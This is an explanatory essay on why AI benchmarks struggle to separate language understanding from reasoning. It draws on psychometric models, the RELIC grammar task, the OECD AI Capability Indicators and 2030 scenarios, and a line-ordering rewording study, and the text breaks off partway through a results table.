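# Language and reasoning in AI systems: why they are hard to measure apart

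## What language ability and reasoning are, and why one system has both

A language model is an AI system trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. Most leading AI systems are reasoning models, which are language models also trained to work through problems step by step before answering, mostly by reinforcement learning (rewarding the system for outputs that pass some check). Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Most reasoning benchmarks put their questions in words and take answers in words, so a system can fail an item because it misread the question or because it could not work out the answer, and it loses the same mark either way. A rise in scores from one year to the next therefore does not by itself show which of the two abilities improved, and this makes progress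 in reasoning harder to forecast.

Solving a simple word problem takes both language ability and reasoning. In one problem from GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of primary-school word problems, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, and the solver has to find how much she earns. A person or a machine has to read the sentences, build a representation of the situation (pay is proportional to time, and the times are in different units, so the calculation is 12 × 50/60), derive the answer, 10, and state it in a form the marker accepts.

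Reading the problem is a language skill and doing the multiplication is not, but it is less clear how to classify the step between them, turning the story into an expression. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) puts the parsing of mathematical structure under comprehension, which comes before solving. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) treat this step as the part that shows reasoning and what follows as mere calculation.

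Psychologists who study how people solve word problems have met the same difficulty. *Word problems* (Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues, 2015) traces what makes such problems hard to the text, the numbers, and the relation between them. That relation makes language and arithmetic hard to separate. Suppose Lena buys three apples and now has eight, and the question is how many she had before. The verb suggests adding but the solution is to subtract, so the trap is partly verbal and partly arithmetical. *The interaction of linguistic and arithmetic factors affects adult performance* found that linguistic and arithmetic complexity interact even in adults, and concluded that the two are not always fully separable.

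### A narrow and a broad sense of language ability

Defining "language ability" clears up some of the confusion. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. The first, formal linguistic competence, is the ability to get the form of language right. Someone who has it in English knows that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" even though the singular "bedroom" comes right before the verb, and that "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine although "a days" is not. It also includes knowing what words mean and how their meanings combine in a sentence.

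Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, and it draws on many capacities that aren't specific to language. Mahowald and colleagues discuss four: formal reasoning (logic, mathematics, solving unfamiliar problems), knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as a story or conversation unfolds, and working out what other people believe and intend.

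Language ability in the broad sense therefore already includes reasoning. The question of whether AI systems have recently improved in language or in reasoning needs the narrow sense, because otherwise some of the same improvement would count as both. An example from the same work shows how much the two senses can differ. Language models had learned to tell well-formed sentences like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" from malformed ones. But when told that the syntax had improved, some of them did not reliably conclude that the semantics had too.

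Mahowald and colleagues base the distinction mainly on evidence that language and reasoning use different networks in the human brain. They also judged that the models of the time had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. Their judgment about functional competence covers only systems from 2024 and earlier, and the distinction does not depend on it.

Formal competence is enough to parse the sentences in Weng's problem, but getting from there to 12 × 50/60 also takes some tracking of the situation and the knowledge that an hour has sixty minutes, both of which belong to functional competence. "Understanding the question", in the sense that matters for a test, therefore requires formal competence and part of functional competence.

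### Reasoning, knowledge and recall

Reasoning here means deriving unstated conclusions from given information, often in several steps. The problem doesn't state that Weng earned $10, so a solver has to derive it. Reasoning uses knowledge, such as the fact that an hour has sixty minutes, but a system may have or lack that knowledge regardless of how well it reasons. Recall is also different from reasoning. If the problem and its solution appeared in a model's training text, the model may produce "10" without deriving it, and the answer looks the same.

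Test designers find it hard to maintain these distinctions. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 18.5% tested reasoning. Among the benchmarks that defined what they measured, nearly half used a definition that others in the field would dispute. Where a concept has no agreed definition, Bean and colleagues suggest at least stating what it excludes, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. They also point out that in tests of common sense it is difficult to tell a failure of reasoning from a gap in knowledge.

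One way to avoid both problems is to invent the test material, because a model cannot recall what did not exist before the test. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with grammars. A program generates a random set of rules and a string of made-up symbols, and the model has to decide whether the rules can produce the string. For example, the string t30 t24 t24 t23 t4 can be produced from a grammar in which a sentence S consists of an NT5 followed by an NT2. A second rule allows an NT5 to become an NT0 followed by another NT5, and other rules list the symbols that each category can become. Applying the first rule once and the second rule three times gives NT0 NT0 NT0 NT5 NT2. Replacing these five categories with t30, t24, t24, t23 and t4 completes the string, after nine rule applications in total.

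The RELIC task is about language, since it asks whether a string is grammatical, but it makes little use of formal competence as defined above. An English speaker rejects "the dogs is asleep" at once, without deriving anything, because they already know English grammar. In RELIC, the system is given the grammar as a list of premises and has to combine them to reach an answer. With up to 500 combining rules and strings of up to 50 symbols, there are many combinations to search. Standard methods for the task take time proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length multiplies the time by eight.

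The eight models that Petty and colleagues tested in April and May 2025 did well on small grammars and short strings, but fell to about chance on large grammars and long strings. The best of them, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, averaged 70.4%, where guessing gives 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, whose written steps could be inspected, tended to write out proper derivations for short strings and switch to rough cues, such as string length, for longer ones.

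The models might have failed at reasoning or at understanding the task. To test this, Petty and colleagues trained two small open models on examples with correct answers. Accuracy did not change significantly, and they inferred that misunderstanding the task was not the main problem. The result is suggestive for those two models but provides little evidence about o3. They also found that success on RELIC correlates with success on other reasoning benchmarks, but it also correlates with success on tests of instruction-following, so these correlations do not settle the question. RELIC's design provides better evidence, because the instructions have the same wording for a grammar of ten rules and for one of several hundred. Misreading the instructions therefore cannot easily explain why accuracy falls as the grammar grows. A larger grammar requires more inference, and the model has to find more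 rules in the prompt and avoid confusing them.

### Where the two abilities meet in current systems

People develop language and a capacity for reasoning over years, from many kinds of experience. A language model gets most of both from text, beginning with learning to predict it. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's internal numerical settings to reduce the error. This reinforces whatever lowers the error, whether it is grammar or something else. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, discuss the unfinished sentence "The capital city of the Netherlands is". A model can continue it better if it has learned how "of the Netherlands" attaches to "the capital city", and if it associates the country with Amsterdam. Similarly, on a page of worked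 sums, the best prediction of the last number is the correct result.

Researchers disagreed about how much prediction teaches a model beyond language itself. Mahowald and colleagues held that prediction alone teaches formal competence but not necessarily functional competence, for which developers were already adding other kinds of training. They granted, though, that a model trained only on words could in principle acquire a good deal of human knowledge and reasoning, because people put so much of both into words. Developers have since added training aimed at reasoning itself, which they apply to models already trained on prediction. Whether the finished system keeps language and reasoning apart internally is a separate, empirical question.

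Language and reasoning also combine in the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Earlier programs for word problems turned the text into only a mathematical expression. *Foundation of Intelligence* (2025) describes language models as writing a rationale that mixes solution steps with explanations in ordinary language, so that understanding the problem, organising the argument and remembering relevant facts all happen in one text.

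Writing out intermediate steps can help a model reason. Cheng and colleagues compared small Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with and without written steps. On whole word problems, the steps raised accuracy by about 63 percentage points on average. They added about 59 points on ready-made sums, but only about 7 on setting up the right expression with letters in place of numbers. These models therefore used the written steps mainly to calculate. Because later steps build on earlier ones, a model that writes poorly, for example by miscopying a quantity from the question, will also reason poorly. And a model that clearly restates a muddled question in its written steps does some of its understanding there, where an observer would look for reasoning.

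People also write and mark the tests in language. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which gives credit only when the system's answer matches a stored one. A system that answers "ten dollars" where the key has "10" may lose the mark, depending on how the scoring program reads answers. The review also found that 21.1% of benchmarks required a structured format, which can itself be hard for models to produce. Complicated instructions can lower weaker models' scores more than stronger models' scores. This last effect distorts comparisons over time the most, because it makes an older, weaker model look worse at reasoning than it was and so exaggerates the progress since.

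Van Dijk and colleagues accept the distinction between formal and functional competence as useful but doubt that the usual tests can apply it to machines. A person who has lost most of their language after a stroke can still show intact thinking by composing music or solving a logic puzzle. The language models of 2023 had no such nonverbal way to show reasoning, and researchers' tests of their common sense and social reasoning all described situations in words. Psychologists who test children's reasoning commonly give a separate language test and correct for the result. Tests with few or no words avoid part of the problem for AI systems, but most reasoning benchmarks are not of that kind.

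### What a score measures

Researchers in educational testing have worked on this problem for decades. They use the term "construct" for the ability a test is meant to measure, as distinct from the score it yields. Reasoning is a construct, and we can't measure it directly the way we measure height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives a practical check. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on geography trivia. If all the scores correlate equally, the mathematics results show only that some models do better on benchmarks in general.

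Irrelevant difficulty is anything that makes a test harder but isn't part of what the test is meant to measure. Messick gave the standard example in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), that of a subject-knowledge test that requires so much reading that poor readers score below what they know. He also described the reverse, irrelevant easiness, where a stray clue or familiar material raises a score. Memorised benchmark items are a clear example of irrelevant easiness.

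Which skills are irrelevant to a test depends on the construct it is meant to measure, and Messick thought deciding this was tricky and contentious. He noted that skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is a proper part of what American mathematics teachers had defined as "mathematical power". Similarly, a tangled sentence in a word problem given to an AI system distorts the score if the construct is reasoning, but belongs in the test if the construct is the ability to solve problems as customers and colleagues actually put them. Much disagreement about whether a model "really failed" at reasoning arises because people choose different constructs without saying so.

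It remains to say how two abilities combine into one score. Write L for the ability to understand the task as worded and R for the ability to reason. In a compensatory model, strength in one makes up for weakness in the other:

score = aL + bR

where a and b are weights that say how much the test draws on each ability. With equal weights of one half, a system with L = 0.9 and R = 0.5 scores 0.7, and so does a system with L = 0.5 and R = 0.9. Ackerman, Gierl and Walker (2003), in *Using Multidimensional Item Response Theory to Evaluate Educational and Psychological Tests*, use a version of this model that passes the sum through an S-shaped curve to turn it into a probability. They draw the result as a map with one ability on each axis, on which all test-takers along the same contour line have the same chance of a right answer.

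The other model treats both abilities as necessary:

P(correct) = P(understand) × P(solve, given understanding)

In this case, the weaker ability limits the score. A system that understands half the questions cannot get more than half of them right, however well it reasons. This is the more natural way to think about most word problems, since being good at multiplying doesn't help someone who has misread the 50 minutes as 50 hours.

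The formula assumes that a system never gets a right answer without understanding the problem, but it can do so by guessing or by using shortcuts. Test theorists account for guessing by adding a floor to the formula. With RELIC's floor of 50%, o3's average of 70.4% corresponds to a product of about 0.41, which could come from perfect understanding and 41% success at solving, or from 64% on each. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review by researchers in mathematics education, describes a shortcut. It calls language models excellent solvers that seem to have perfected a trick familiar from pupils, getting word problems right without making sense of them. "Understand" in the formula can therefore mean only that the system arrives at the right representation of the problem, by whatever route.

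Under either model, a single score cannot show how much a system understands and how well it solves what it understands. A score of 54% fits a system that understands 90% of the questions and solves 60% of those, but it also fits one that understands 60% and solves 90% of those. If the score rises to 72%, the first system may have improved from 60% to 80% at solving, or the second from 60% to 80% at understanding. Reporting the rise as progress in reasoning would be right for the first system and wrong for the second. The ambiguity shrinks as understanding approaches 100%, because nearly all further improvement must then come from solving. Evaluators need to establish that understanding is that high for every system they compare on a given benchmark, including the oldest.

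Total scores do not even show which of the two models is right. In *Comparison of Two Logistic Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models*, Spray, Davey and colleagues (1990) simulated a 20-item test under each model, matched so that every item was equally hard on average under both. The distributions of total scores were almost identical. Telling them apart reliably would have required at least 1,678 test-takers under each model if the two abilities were unrelated, and 15,311 if they correlated at 0.75. Answers to single items were slightly more informative, but an ideal judge who saw one answer would have identified the right model less than 60% of the time.

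High correlations are common. Among more than two thousand Dutch primary-school pupils, *The Language Factor in Elementary Mathematics Test* found correlations of 0.81 to 0.87 between skill at plain computation and skill at problems set in a realistic context. These skills roughly match the two parts into which Cheng and colleagues divide a word problem, though they are not the same as language and reasoning. Few comparisons of AI systems include anywhere near 15,000 systems.

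Researchers can separate the two abilities by adding a second test that depends on only one of them. Cheng and colleagues put Weng's problem in four forms: the original; the bare calculation 12 × 50/60; the original with a request for the expression only; and a version in which she earns x dollars an hour for y minutes, again asking for the expression. When the models answered without written steps, they consistently made fewer errors in setting up expressions than in computing them. A low score on the original alone would have suggested that they did not understand the problem, when much of the trouble was arithmetic. They also made many errors in the expressions. With letters in place of numbers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 45.7% right and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model got 76.8%. All such comparisons assume that a skill works the same way when tested alone as it does within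 the whole problem. The adults who had trouble when wording and arithmetic were combined are a reason to check that assumption each time.

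## The OECD's capability scales and its scenarios for 2030

In June 2025 the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), an intergovernmental body known in education for its PISA tests of 15-year-olds, published the AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that compare AI with human abilities. One covers Language and another covers Problem solving, which the OECD defines in terms of multi-step reasoning. This gives language and reasoning roughly separate ratings instead of a single mixed score, but the two scales overlap. In February 2026 several OECD staff used the same scales to describe what AI might be able to do by 2030. The overlap carries through to these scenarios, so a policymaker can't see from them how much of the expected progress is progress in reasoning.

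### How the scales and ratings work

The other seven scales cover social interaction; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking (monitoring one's own reasoning and judging how far to trust it); knowledge, learning and memory; vision; physical manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving pages in a web search, and level 5 is performance that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. The levels mark differences in kind, so the step from 2 to 3 need not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4.

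Thirty computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts formed the core group behind the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed the work in late 2024. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, people and AI systems would ideally take the same formal tests. Many abilities have no such tests, so the experts used whatever evidence they could find, including competitions and studies of individual systems, and filled the gaps with their own judgement.

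Language has thousands of tests, more than most abilities. Researchers divide the field into roughly 40 types of task, such as translation, question answering and dialogue, and the Language scale is based on a sample of half of them. The Problem solving scale uses five to ten AI benchmarks for each level. Assigning a level from test results still takes judgement, and the level that a type of task corresponds to can change when researchers make its tests harder.

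A rating describes the best that AI as a whole can do reliably. Ratings on different scales may therefore come from different kinds of systems, which matters for the Language and Problem solving scales.

### Language and Problem solving, level by level

Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro, who wrote the Language scale, divide language capability into six dimensions. Three are meaning (as carried by words, grammar, discourse and style), the forms of communication a system can handle (speech or text, understanding or producing), and the number of languages it covers. The other three are its access to knowledge, its ability to reason about that knowledge, and its ability to learn. This broad definition of language ability therefore includes reasoning. They intend every dimension to advance as the overall level rises.

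Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen wrote the Problem-solving scale. Its four dimensions are the types of solution a problem requires, the range of alternatives to consider, the complexity of the expert knowledge involved, and the difficulty of putting the problem into a structured form and interpreting the result. Shortened versions of the two scales follow.

| Level | Language | Problem solving |
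|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords in one language, with no knowledge of the world and no reasoning. Typical task: keyword web search. | Solves fully specified problems in precise technical terms, such as equations or logical constraints. |
| 2 | Writes grammatical sentences, draws on a single body of text, and does basic problem solving. Typical task: parsing syntax. | Combines quantities with qualitative relations, such as those of space and time, and predicts how a situation may change. Problems come in the usual concepts of a field. |
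| 3 | Gets meanings right reliably and shows some problem solving, logic and social reasoning. Typical tasks: scoring essays, classifying texts. | Solves problems described in everyday language, turning informal descriptions into structured models. Reasons about what people think and intend. |
| 4 | Interprets context properly, analyses complex subjects with knowledge on the scale of the web, and covers some languages with few resources. Typical task: dialogue. | Identifies problems in a complex social setting and develops an approach to them. Solves everyday and some professional problems. |
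| 5 | Handles style, tone and humour, thinks critically with up-to-date knowledge, and learns any language from little data. Typical tasks: describing videos, structured reasoning tasks. | Solves unstructured problems that cross several fields and involve social complexity. Persuades people and explains professional knowledge accessibly. |

The Language column explicitly mentions reasoning at every level except level 4, which involves analysing complex subjects and so presumably requires some. Systems at level 1 have no reasoning, those at level 2 can do basic problem solving, and the typical examples at level 5 include structured reasoning tasks.

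The levels in the Problem-solving column also depend a good deal on language. The GSM8K problem about Weng's pay fits level 1 as the bare calculation 12 × 50/60. With the same arithmetic told as a story, it fits level 3, where the OECD's examples include word problems from standardised tests. A problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best pre-university mathematicians, may be far harder, but it usually comes in standard mathematical terms and so matches the wording of level 2.

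Forbus and Kyllonen rank problems this way because they hold that the hardest remaining challenges are recognising a problem in an everyday situation and giving it a structured form, which takes common sense and an understanding of people. Cheng and colleagues likewise counted structuring the problem as reasoning. But a system whose only fault is misreading the description will also fail to reach level 3.

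### The ratings of late 2024

The experts finalised their ratings in November 2024. They put AI at level 3 on Language, level 2 on Problem solving, and level 2 or 3 on each of the other scales.

According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, the experts placed language models at the threshold between levels 2 and 3 on Language. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o had wide knowledge and worked in many languages, but they hallucinated (stated false information as fact), could not keep learning after training, and could not carry out well-formed analytical reasoning. The experts still gave them level 3 because the models had most of its other features.

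However, the OECD credits AI systems with "advanced logical and social reasoning ability" in its one-line summary of level 3, while the full scale lists only "some forms of problem solving, logic and social reasoning". Someone who read only the summary table would get nearly the opposite of the experts' view of reasoning in language models.

The level 2 rating for Problem solving came from symbolic systems, not language models. Symbolic systems are programs that apply explicit rules to input in a formal notation, for example to plan logistics or to check that a design meets its specification. They outperform people in such well-defined domains. The OECD said language models could take problems in natural language, a level 3 capability, but were brittle and nearer level 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle. *From PISA to AI*, a post about the new scales by the OECD's project team, simply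 put them at level 1.

The experts treated poor reasoning differently on the two scales. Knowledge and fluency made up for it on the Language scale, as in a compensatory score, but good comprehension did not make up for it on the Problem solving scale, which is closer to a score that requires both abilities. The ratings 3 and 2 also don't describe any one system, since language models were rated 3 and 1. The split description is more useful than either pair of ratings because it separates understanding a problem from solving it.

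These ratings are two years old and date from when reasoning models were just arriving. The experts considered an early one, the preview of OpenAI's o1, and found it still too brittle. The project team left o3 and DeepSeek's R1 for the next edition, and OECD staff promised an update for early 2026. No new ratings seem to have appeared. The project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed none in June 2026, and there are none among the latest entries in *AI Risk & Accountability*, an OECD publication list that runs to mid-November 2026.

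In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is hard to reconcile with an inability to reason analytically. The ratings still show how the OECD divides up abilities, but they are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

### Scores for 2030

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) nevertheless had to start from the late-2024 ratings in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They reviewed research available up to October 2025, interviewed nine experts, extrapolated some trends, and used the results to build four scenarios. In Progress Stalls, AI in 2030 is much as it was in 2025. In Progress Slows, it can do well-scoped tasks that would take a person hours or days. In Progress Continues, it can do many purely digital professional tasks that would take a person about a month. In Progress Accelerates, it matches or surpasses people in most or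 all cognitive abilities.

Each scenario has two variants, in which particular abilities end up higher or lower than in the scenario itself or, in the case of superintelligence, nearly all of them go beyond the human level. Hobbs and colleagues give scores on all nine scales. These are the scores for Language and Problem solving:

| Scenario or variant | Language | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|
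| Ratings of late 2024 | 3 | 2 |
| Progress Stalls | 3 | 2 |
| Variant A of Progress Stalls: AI as a Narrow Tool | 3 | 3 |
| Progress Slows | 4 | 3 |
| Progress Continues | 4 | 4 |
| Variant E of Progress Continues: Forgetful AI | 4 | 3 |
| Progress Accelerates | 5 | 5 |

Five of the other six variants have the same two scores as their scenario, and the superintelligence variant scores above 5 on both.

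Variant A comes closest to forecasting better reasoning without better language. In it, developers use reinforcement learning to train AI on specific forms of reasoning, and it improves at tasks such as coding and mathematics but not much at others. Problem solving rises from 2 to 3 while Language stays at 3. There is some reason to expect this. Hobbs and colleagues think progress will be fastest where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics, and they note that gains from reasoning training seem to carry over to other tasks less well than gains from learning to predict text.

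It is less clear that the AI in Variant A would reach level 3 on Problem solving, because that level also includes moral reasoning and working out what people intend, and a narrow tool for coding or theorem proving might do neither. The one-point rise is also for AI as a whole. If the tool is a language model, it started at level 1 and would have to rise two points to reach level 3.

In the four main scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues assume that the relative rates of progress on different abilities stay roughly in line with current trends. Applying this assumption to language and reasoning requires knowing how fast each has been improving. The indicators do not show this, because the experts have published only one set of ratings, and measuring a trend requires at least two.

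Hobbs and colleagues extrapolate only trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. For Progress Continues, they assume that the length AI can manage with a 50% success rate keeps doubling at its current pace, and for Progress Slows, that each doubling takes 30% longer. They estimate that in 2030 AI will manage mathematical reasoning tasks of 3 hours if progress stalls, 17 days if it slows and more than a month if it continues. They make such estimates for seven kinds of task, including scientific reasoning, software engineering and driving, but none measures language ability. The expected rate of progress in Language must therefore rest on judgement and on other benchmarks. Many of these mix language and reasoning, and projecting a mixed score introduces its own errors.

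In the interviews, Hobbs and colleagues asked the experts whether they expected different abilities to improve in tandem or at different rates, but the summary of the answers groups language and reasoning together. The first area of faster progress it lists is "Language and reasoning for well-defined static tasks". The explanation that follows mentions mathematics, programming and structured reasoning tasks for which good data exist, but no improvement in language as such. The areas of slower progress include problem solving that generalises beyond narrow domains such as mathematics. At least as summarised, the experts distinguished between well-defined and open-ended problems, which leaves open how much of the faster progress they expected in language and how much in reasoning.

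### What a one-point rise in Language would mean

If the OECD's experts raise Language from level 3 to level 4 in 2030, as in the Progress Slows scenario, the implications for reasoning depend on how strictly they apply the levels. The OECD has described the rule in two ways. In its overview, it requires a system to show most aspects of a level consistently and reliably. In its account of the method, it says that AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the capability up to that level, although a particular system may lack some.

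If all aspects are necessary, AI at level 4 must have reached that level on all six dimensions, including reasoning. Since the experts thought in 2024 that reasoning was below level 3, a rise to level 4 would mean reasoning had improved considerably.

The experts evidently used the looser rule for language models, because under the strict one those models would not have reached level 3. The OECD does not specify how many aspects count as "most". For illustration, take it to be four of the six dimensions, and suppose none has yet reached level 4. Language could then rise from 3 to 4 because AI had become better at nuance, handled more forms of communication, covered more languages and drew on wider knowledge, with no change in reasoning or learning. (Covering more languages well might itself lift reasoning scores, since models do worse on reasoning tasks in languages with little training text.)

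Suppose instead that three dimensions have already reached level 4. If reasoning then improved enough to become the fourth, the whole rise in the Language score would come from reasoning. If only one other dimension had reached level 4, reasoning could go from poor to excellent without changing the Language score.

A one-point rise therefore does not, on its own, imply that reasoning improved, or by how much. One could still guess that it did, for reasons other than the score. The OECD called weak reasoning a bottleneck for further progress in language, and Graham, Graesser and Ribeiro list the lack of advanced reasoning among the limits on AI's language performance.

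The scenario descriptions do not settle the matter either. In Progress Slows, AI can do researcher-level structured reasoning in mathematics and science, and in Progress Continues it outclasses experts in many forms of structured reasoning. Hobbs and colleagues put Language at 4 in both scenarios, although structured reasoning tasks are typical of level 5 on that scale. Their description of Progress Slows is mostly about knowledge, reasoning, memory and acting on a user's behalf, and it contains nothing about grammar, tone or additional languages that would explain why Language should rise to 4.

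### Whether the two scores can move independently

In the scenarios, Problem solving sometimes changes while Language stays the same. It is one point higher in Variant A than in Progress Stalls, and in Progress Continues than in Progress Slows. Hobbs and colleagues included the variants to show what happens when abilities advance at unusual rates, but none of the eight differs from its main scenario in Language alone. In Forgetful AI, they write that poor memory hampers both problem solving and the language capabilities that depend on context, but they lower Problem solving from 4 to 3 and leave Language at 4. Across all twelve scenarios and variants, Problem solving is never above Language or more than one point below it.

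The definitions explain part of this pattern. A symbolic planner can reach level 2 on Problem solving without understanding everyday language. From level 3 on, a system has to understand ordinary descriptions, which takes a fair amount of language ability. Level 5 on the Language scale requires critical thinking, so it would be odd to give that level to a system that reasoned badly. The two scores can differ most around levels 3 and 4, where three of the four scenarios put Language.

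Even there, a single change can raise both scores. A system might reason well about problems in technical notation but misread stories. If it learns to read stories, its Language score may go up, and its Problem solving score may also go from 2 to 3, although its reasoning hasn't improved. Another system might read well but reason badly, as the experts judged language models to do in 2024. Better reasoning could raise its Problem solving score from 1 to 3 and leave its Language score at 3. A rise in Problem solving alone is therefore fairly good evidence of better reasoning, provided the system already understood its problems. When both scores rise, as they do from the late-2024 ratings in three of the four main scenarios, the cause can't be determined from the scores.

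### The case for broad scales, and a later use of them

The OECD made its scales this broad partly because governments can grasp a handful of human abilities more easily than a long list of tasks. Economists often study the effects of AI on work task by task, but a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, and most of them draw on several abilities at once. The OECD also argues that human abilities are relatively fixed, whereas advances in AI can quickly make a framework built on benchmarks alone outdated.

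Real work also combines these abilities. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* gives the example of a teacher adapting lessons to pupils' varying needs. It tentatively estimates that this requires level 5 in Language, to explain things clearly and tailor feedback; level 4 in Problem solving, to find out what is keeping a pupil from understanding; and level 5 in Social interaction. For judging whether AI could do the teacher's task, it matters little which scale reflects a failure of reasoning, as long as one of them does. This is a good defence of the scales for their main purpose, but not for using the same numbers to work out which ability has improved. The OECD does not recommend the scales for fine distinctions, and calls them too broad for evaluating specific AI applications.

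The OECD also presents the indicators as a beta version and lists managing "overlapping capabilities" among the next steps. It has already pointed out one inconsistency, that critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 on the metacognition scale while critical thinking appears only at level 5 on the language scale. It accepts that future versions may need to harmonise the two.

Hobbs and colleagues are also careful to describe the scenarios as plausible futures, not predictions. They attach no probabilities to them and call the scores hypothetical. The 4 for Language in the Progress Slows scenario therefore illustrates how far AI might get, and it would be unfair to fault it as a forecast. Governments may still plan around such figures, so it matters what a 4 could mean.

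The same overlap appears in a later measure of how exposed jobs are to AI. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares AI's capabilities on the nine scales with what each occupation requires, and combines the results into an AI Capability Gap index. A small gap means AI is close to having the abilities the occupation needs. The gaps are smallest for routine information processing, administrative work and other tasks that people can reduce to rules. Some occupations are most exposed to "language and reasoning systems" and others to robotics and machine vision, so language and reasoning count as one kind of exposure.

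The teacher's task shows how the overlap could affect such an index. AI is rated 3 on Language and 2 on Problem solving, two levels short of what the task requires on each. If AI improved only at reasoning and the experts therefore raised both ratings by one level, the combined shortfall would drop from four levels to two. If reasoning counted only towards Problem solving, the shortfall would drop to three. An index that adds or averages the gaps would therefore count the improvement in reasoning twice and make the teacher's job look closer to automation than it is.

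## One ordering problem put in different words

Researchers can separate language from reasoning more sharply by keeping a problem's logic fixed and changing only its wording. If a system's answer then changes, the logic alone can't explain the change. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with a simple problem about people in a line. Swapping one pair of words for another changed one model's score by more than 20 points. Letting a newer model reason at length removed nearly all its errors on lists of up to 1,024 names. It is less clear whether the errors come from misunderstanding or from bad reasoning.

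### How the test works

A program puts n people in a hidden order and writes n − 1 sentences, each comparing two neighbours. It then shuffles the sentences and asks a yes/no question about the two people at the ends. With four people the problem might read:

*Bob is in front of Carla. Amy is in front of Bob. Carla is in front of Dan. Is Amy in front of Dan?*

The matched version has the same hidden order and the same question, but the program turns some of the sentences round and shuffles them again:

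*Carla is behind Bob. Dan is behind Carla. Amy is in front of Bob. Is Amy in front of Dan?*

The answer is yes both times. Jiang and Zhai repeatedly doubled the number of people from 4 to 1,024, with 200 pairs of problems at each of the nine sizes. Half of the correct answers are yes, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Each problem also lists everyone's name in random order. An early version of the program mistakenly listed the names in the order the people were standing. Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% on that version and 77.3% when the names were shuffled. This is irrelevant easiness in Messick's sense, because the ordered list revealed the answer.

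Jiang and Zhai call their approach competence-based evaluation. It tests whether a model can apply a rule, rather than solve a fixed set of problems. Here the rule is that anyone in front of a person is also in front of everybody behind that person. A model meets the standard only if it applies the rule correctly to lists of every length and in every equivalent wording. No finite test can prove that a model does this, but a test can reveal failures, and testers can lengthen the lists as models improve.

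One comparison in the paper's sample problem is the wrong way round, so the answer doesn't follow. The test can't have had this fault throughout, because OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still got 84.1% right when the program turned every sentence round. If the program had changed "in front of" to "behind" without swapping the names, it would have reversed the whole line, and a model that followed the sentences would have been wrong nearly every time.

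### Three outcomes instead of one score

A model can get both versions of a problem right, both wrong, or exactly one right. Write R, D and U for the shares of pairs with each outcome. Then

R + D + U = 1

average accuracy = R + U/2

agreement between versions = R + D

GPT-5-mini's results show why the average is not enough. It scored 70.0% on the original front/behind problems and 72.0% on the matched ones, which looks stable. With those scores, the share of pairs with exactly one right answer could have been anywhere from 2% to 58%, and it was 32.9%. The model got only the original right in 278 pairs and only the matched version right in 314, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

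High agreement isn't a good sign by itself either, because a model can give the same wrong answer to both versions. On lists of eight people, Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer to both versions 75.3% of the time, but its accuracy was below 60% on each. Across all list sizes, its answers matched no more often than would be expected by chance, given its bias towards one answer.

Some of the instability comes from chance rather than wording, because these models pick their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently on a second try. Jiang and Zhai measured this by sending each original problem twice. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer 75.1% of the time, compared with 67.1% across the two versions, so most of its inconsistency would probably have appeared without any rewording. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer on 96.4% of repeats but only 87.9% of the time across the two versions,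 so rewording seems to affect its answers more than chance does.

GPT-4.1's results also show that an ordinary score can miss many inconsistent answers on long lists. With 4 people, the model got both versions right in 97.0% of pairs. With 1,024 people, it still scored 77.5% on the original wording, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of valid pairs (those where both answers were readable as yes or no) and exactly one right in another 32.7%.

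### Familiar and invented words

The program can also tell the same story in other words. Jiang and Zhai took the same hidden orders and replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right". They ran six models with reasoning switched off or at its minimum, and these are the percentages correct over all nine sizes:

| Model | Front/behind, original | Front/behind, matched | Left/right, original | Left/right, matched |
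|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 80.4 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4 | 72.9 | 86.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9 | 71.4 | 79.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6 | 53.3 | 64.2 | 66.1 |

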